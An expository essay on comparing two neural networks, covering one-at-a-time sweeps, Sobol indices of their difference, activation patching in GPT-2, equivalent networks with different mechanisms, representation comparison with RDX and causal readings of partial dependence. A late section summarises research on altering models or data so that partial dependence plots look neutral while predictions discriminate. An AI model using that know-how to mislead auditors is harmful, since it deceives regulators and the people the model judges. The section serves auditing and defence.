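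The percentages don't measure how much the sweeps reveal, because they depend on which shape is drawn around the sweeps. The ball contains them, but so does a diamond with its corners at the ends of the sweeps, and with ten inputs the diamond fills only about one part in 3.6 million of the cube. The volume of the test points themselves isn't a useful measure either, since any finite set of points, including a random one, has zero volume.

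If the inputs do not interact, sweeps from one baseline determine the difference between two networks everywhere, even at untested points such as the corners of the input range. Saltelli and colleagues accept such sweeps only for linear models. That is right for the version they describe, which moves each input only to its minimum and maximum. A sweep with a fine grid also follows curves, so it works for nonlinear models too, as long as the inputs do not interact.

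If there are interactions, even a large share offers no protection. The ball fills 79% of the square, but f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) and g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) differ at half of the points inside it, and their sweeps from the centre are identical. The problem is worse for the same two networks with ten inputs:

F(x) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) + … + ReLU(x10)

G(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x10)

All ten sweeps from zero still match, so with 50 grid points per sweep, an experimenter would run each network 500 times and find no difference. But F is greater than G whenever the inputs have mixed signs. If each input is independently as likely to be positive as negative, a single random test would reveal the difference 99.8% of the time.

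Random inputs can also miss differences between networks. If two networks differ only when all ten inputs are in the top tenth of their ranges, about one random sample in ten billion will reveal the difference. An experimenter who suspects a problem with extreme inputs can test them directly, as Baste and colleagues did with storms, so it makes sense to use both random and chosen inputs.

Saltelli and colleagues also say that modellers keep changing one input at a time because any change in the output must come from the input that moved, because they trust their baseline, and because models crash less often when few inputs change. The first reason is an advantage when comparing networks, since it shows which input produced a difference. The last hardly applies, since a network returns an output for almost any numbers. In the journal version of their review, they found that 42% of the highly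 cited sensitivity analyses they examined didn't explore the input space properly.

### Sobol indices of the difference

The usual alternative is to compute Sobol indices, which divide the variance of an output among the inputs and their interactions. They work just as well for the difference D between two networks. If the inputs are independent, D is the sum of its overall average, a part for each input, a part for each pair of inputs, and so on, and the variances of these parts add up to the variance of D.

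The first-order index of input j is the share that belongs to that input alone:

S_j = Var( E[D | x_j] ) / Var(D)

Here E[D | x_j] is the average of D over the other inputs, which is the partial dependence of D when the inputs are independent. The total index T_j adds the shares of all the interactions that involve input j:

T_j = E[ Var(D | all inputs except x_j) ] / Var(D)

An input takes part in interactions if T_j is greater than S_j. Ten inputs have 1,013 possible interactions, and reporting both indices for every input avoids listing them all.

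For the two small networks, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the indices are

| Function | S_1 | S_2 | Interaction | T_1 and T_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| g | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| D = f − g | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Interactions account for none of the variance in f and only a fifth of the variance in g, but four fifths of the variance in the difference between them. The two networks respond similarly to each input on its own, so most of that response cancels when one is subtracted from the other. An experimenter who saw only the indices for f and g might decide that sweeps were enough for both, and would then miss most of the difference.

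The indices are shares, so they don't show whether the difference is large. A constant offset also doesn't affect them. In this example f is higher than g by 1/6 on average, and this offset accounts for a third of the mean squared difference. The average and variance of D should therefore appear next to the indices.

Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, describe a standard way to estimate the total indices. Applied to a difference, it has five steps:

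1. Draw N random inputs, and then a second set of N.
2. Run both networks on the first set and subtract the outputs to get D.
3. For input j, copy the first set but take the value of that input from the second set.
4. Run both networks on the copies and record how much D changes in each case.
5. Square the changes, average them, halve the result and divide by the variance of D.

The halving is necessary because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. Repeating steps 3 to 5 for every input takes N × (d + 1) runs of each network, or 21,000 with 20 inputs and N = 1,000.

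Each copy still differs from its original in one input, but the originals provide many baselines instead of one. This is the best reply to the coverage objection because it keeps the simple comparison without depending on the centre. If every total index is zero and D is zero on average, the networks agree almost everywhere that the random inputs can fall, although an estimate of zero from a finite sample is weaker evidence of this.

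*A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* applies the indices to a physical model of how much stress a material bears. The model has ten uncertain parameters. One explains about 70% of the variance, two others explain about 10% and 5%, and the largest interaction explains 6%. Sweeps would therefore show most of the variation in that model's output.

The same review shows how to reduce the number of runs with an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave about the same indices as a direct method that used two million. For a weather model that takes one second per run, the runs would take 17 minutes instead of 23 days. But an emulator can smooth over a narrow difference between two networks, so it is riskier for comparing networks than for ranking the inputs of a single network.

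Sobol indices also require independent inputs. For dependent inputs, the review recommends Shapley values, which divide each interaction fairly among the inputs involved and always add up to the total variance. In the running example, each input's Shapley value would be 0.5, its own 0.1 plus half of the 0.8 interaction.

### Removing one part at a time inside a network

The coverage problem also arises when researchers change a network's internal parts instead of its inputs. In activation patching, they replace one part's output with its value from another run and measure how much the network's final output changes. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that testing parts separately can lead to wrong conclusions about what they do together.

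One test gives GPT-2 small, an early language model, prompts in which an event lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17", with the event and year varied. In this example, a good continuation is a number above 32. The researchers measured performance as the average raw score the model gives to endings above the starting year's, minus the average for the other endings. To remove a block of the network, they replaced its output with its average output over prompts whose starting year ends in 01.

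Removing one early block, MLP1, lowered the score by 0.374, and removing the next, MLP2, lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate losses, 0.891. This interaction occurs because the two blocks have partly the same function, so each can partly compensate for the loss of the other. For most of the other pairs of early blocks, the joint loss was smaller than the sum, because one block depends on the other's output. Testing one part at a time can therefore underestimate or overestimate the combined effect.

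The baseline matters here too. In another task, GPT-2 has to name the right person in a sentence with two names. Putting the normal output of one attention head, a part that moves information between words, into a run with different names improved the score by 2.58. Removing the same head from a normal run lowered it by less than 0.3, because other heads compensated. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use four runs to measure the gap between these two results, with the same four-point contrast that isolates an interaction on a difference surface.

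They also prove that the interaction is zero when the effects of the part and of the rest of the network simply add in the output. The interaction tends to be small when the two prompts are nearly identical, much as a small pulse often keeps a network within one linear piece.

### The same function from different parts

Suppose a comparison covers every input and finds no difference at all. The networks are then the same function, but they may still compute it differently. For any number z,

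ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z)

If z is 3, the right side is 3 + 0, and if z is −3, it is −3 + 3. This identity makes it possible to build g in another way:

q(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + ReLU(−x1 − x2)

The network q adds its inputs directly to the output and has one hidden unit that corrects the result when their sum is negative. The unit in g is active on one side of the line x1 + x2 = 0, and the unit in q is active on the other:

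| Point | Unit in g | Unit in q | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The difference surface is zero everywhere, so Schlüter and colleagues' exact subtraction can't distinguish the two networks, and nor can sweeps, pulses or Sobol indices. That result is correct, because anyone who only uses the outputs can replace one network with the other.

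What the probes leave unexplained becomes a problem if somebody changes the networks. Both g and q output 2 at (1, 1) and 0 at (−1, −1). Removing the hidden unit from each network lowers g's output at (1, 1) to 0 and q's output at (−1, −1) to −2, but leaves the other two outputs unchanged.

Further training can also make g and q differ, even though they match at every input beforehand. Suppose an engineer trains both networks on the single example (1, 1) until each outputs 3. In g, training scales up the hidden unit, which makes the function 1.5·ReLU(x1 + x2). In q, the hidden unit is off at (1, 1), so ordinary training can't adjust it and changes only the direct connections, which gives 1.5·(x1 + x2) + ReLU(−x1 − x2). Both networks now give 3 at (1, 1), but at (−1, −1), g still gives 0 while q gives −1. The engineer therefore has to compare the networks again after training.

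Different weights alone are not evidence of a different mechanism, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the weight tables but not the calculation.

### Comparing internal representations

To compare what happens inside two networks, researchers need a method that doesn't pair their units. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) propose one for images in *Representational Difference Explanations*, or RDX. It compares embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each image. Networks tend to give similar embeddings to images they treat as similar. RDX looks for images that are close together in network A but not in network B:

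1. Run both networks on the same images and collect the embeddings.
2. In each network, rank all the other images by their distance from a given image, so the nearest has rank 1.
3. For every pair of images, compare the rank in A with the rank in B.
4. Group images that are much closer in A than in B, and show a small grid from each group to a person.
5. Repeat with A and B exchanged.

If r_A and r_B are the two ranks, the comparison in step 3 is

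tanh( γ·(r_A − r_B) / min(r_A, r_B) )

where γ is an adjustable setting. The division makes differences between close neighbours count more. Ranks of 1 and 101 give a ratio of −100, while ranks of 500 and 600 give only −0.2, although both pairs differ by 100. The tanh then keeps very large ratios from dominating.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RDX on a small network that recognises the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8. They compared an early checkpoint that was 94% accurate with a later one that was 98% accurate. A standard method that extracts typical images for each checkpoint separately produced nearly the same image grids for both. RDX found groups of images that only the early checkpoint represented as similar, which is a more useful clue to what the network learned between the two checkpoints.

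The main score used to evaluate RDX is the share of image pairs in its grids that are closer in one network than in the other. RDX selects images for this property, so a high score doesn't show that people can interpret the grids or that the differences affect any output. For example, if the hidden units of the networks g and q are used as embeddings, g maps (1, 1) to 2 and (0.5, 0.5) to 1, while q maps both to 0. RDX could report this as a difference even though the two networks give the same output for every input.

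Embeddings can also differ in unimportant ways, for example if one network's are a stretched or rotated version of the other's. RDX can first transform A's embeddings to match B's as closely as possible. Even then, it shows which images the networks organise differently, but not which calculation is responsible. Activation patching can test whether a particular calculation is responsible by changing it and measuring the effect. Both methods need access to the networks' internals.

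### When a curve describes cause and effect

A sweep shows how a network's output changes when somebody edits a number in its input. Changing the real quantity that the number represents may have a different effect.

Suppose half of the patients with a disease are young and half are old. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 80% to 90% for the young and from 40% to 50% for the old. Doctors treat 20% of the young and 80% of the old. One network receives only the treatment as input, while another also receives the patient's age. If both predict perfectly from what they receive, they give these results:

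| Network's inputs | Recovery without treatment | Recovery with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment only | 72% | 58% |
| Treatment and age (partial dependence) | 60% | 70% |

In the first network, treatment seems to reduce recovery by 14 percentage points, because most treated patients are old. The second network gives the correct increase of 10 points.

The second curve has a causal meaning because age satisfies the back-door criterion. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* defines this criterion on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The input under study must not affect any of the other inputs, and those other inputs must block every path to the outcome that starts with an arrow into the input under study. Here the path runs from treatment back to age and then to recovery.

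Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, credit Zhao and Hastie with the result that partial dependence estimates a causal effect if the other inputs meet this criterion. The reason is that the formula for the effect has the same form as partial dependence:

average outcome if everyone had x = t = average over z of E[ outcome | x = t, z ]

where z stands for the other inputs. Partial dependence uses the network's output in place of the expected outcome. The network must therefore predict that outcome well for every combination in the average, which is hard to ensure with correlated inputs, since some combinations are missing from the data. The average is also over the whole population, so it needn't apply to any one patient.

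Adding more inputs doesn't always help. Suppose each millimetre of rain adds 0.2 mm of runoff directly and also wets the soil by 0.4 mm, and each millimetre of soil water adds another 0.5 mm of runoff. The total effect is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 mm. If a network receives both rain and soil water, a sweep of rain holds soil water fixed, so its slope is 0.2. This is the correct direct effect, but it omits the runoff that a rainier day adds by wetting the soil. A network that receives only rain could have a slope of 0.4, so the two curves may differ without either network being wrong.

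*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) offers a remedy. An experimenter first specifies a causal model of how the inputs affect each other, then changes one input and lets the others respond. In the example, adding 1 mm of rain would also add 0.4 mm of soil water, and the first network's curve would have a slope of 0.4. Ordinary sweeps and partial dependence are special cases. To compare two networks, an experimenter should use the same causal model for both, since otherwise the curves could differ because of the assumptions. The results are only reliable if that model is correct, and in many fields nobody knows how the inputs affect each other.

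### Effect plots that hide a model's behaviour

A dishonest developer can also use the artificial inputs in a partial dependence curve to mislead. Xin and colleagues show that a model can be altered so that its partial dependence curves look neutral, although it still discriminates in almost all of its predictions on real data. They demonstrated this with car insurance claims and with data from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The attack works because partial dependence uses unrealistic inputs and lets opposite effects cancel out.

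Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021) showed in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning* that altering the data used to draw a partial dependence plot can also bend or shift its curve. An auditor with a trusted copy of the data could avoid this by redrawing the plot from that copy. Redrawing wouldn't help if only the model had been altered, because the original plot would already have used genuine data.

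These attacks matter because, according to Xin and colleagues, insurers are expected under guidelines for US state insurance regulators to supply plots of how each input affects the predictions of certain models. A neutral curve in such a plot is not enough to show that a model treats people fairly.

The best protection is to test the model on real cases as well. An auditor can compare predictions for real people who are similar except for the sensitive attribute, and look at individual curves near the data instead of only their average. If the auditor has an earlier version of the model, subtracting one version's outputs from the other's may show that the two agree on real cases but differ widely on artificial ones.

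That pattern alone doesn't prove manipulation, because Apley's networks had erratic partial dependence curves despite nearly equal accuracy, and nobody had tampered with them. But it means the curves are a poor guide to how the model treats real people.

### Images and text

Moving a photograph one pixel to the right can change most of its pixel values, although a person sees the same picture. Text is also hard to sweep, because language models receive it as pieces called tokens, which are numbered arbitrarily. A sweep through the token numbers would step through unrelated words.

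One solution is to construct a meaningful axis, for example by gradually rotating or darkening a photograph, and plot both networks' outputs against the angle or brightness. This works like an ordinary sweep, but it finds differences only along axes the experimenter thought of. RDX can help find others by showing which images one network groups together and the other separates. The experimenter can then check whether the networks' outputs for those images differ too. Kondapaneni and colleagues use RDX to compare several pairs of networks, including CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and a copy of CLIP fine-tuned on photographs from the nature platform iNaturalist.

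For text, the closest equivalent to a paired run is a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues change the starting year in one task, a word from singular to plural in another, and "she" to "he" in a third. They use the pairs to study the parts of one model at a time, and an experimenter could also give the same pairs to two models, or to one model before and after fine-tuning.

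Let L be the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of another. The response of a model to the change is

r = L(changed prompt) − L(original prompt)

Suppose changing the prompt raises L from 0.5 to 2.0 before fine-tuning (r = 1.5) and from 1.6 to 2.3 afterwards (r = 0.7). The fine-tuned model favors the first answer more strongly with both prompts, but its L changes less than half as much between them. Comparing the two models' probabilities for only one prompt would show the stronger preference but not the smaller response to the prompt change.

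Some prompts allow a real sweep. In the task about years, an experimenter can vary the starting year from 1702 to 1798 and plot the probability each model assigns to later years.

Comparing different models is harder if they divide text into different tokens. Vaidvanathan and colleagues left Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 out of this task because these models don't produce the last two digits of a year as a single token. Comparing the probability of the whole answer avoids this problem. If a model gives "4" a probability of 0.5 and then "2" a probability of 0.6, the probability of "42" is 0.3. A model and its fine-tuned copy normally use the same tokens, so their probabilities are directly comparable.

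The rest of the prompt acts as the baseline, and the results can depend heavily on it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the effects of 26 attention heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. For 22 of them, the standard deviation across the pairs was larger than the average effect. An experimenter should use many prompts and compare the two models on each one before averaging, as with ICE curves.

Changing one word can change more than the experimenter intended. Replacing "doctor" with "surgeon" makes the job more specific, but it also introduces a rarer word and may change the number of tokens. If two models respond differently, any of these changes could be the cause. Testing several replacements that share only the intended change helps narrow down the cause.
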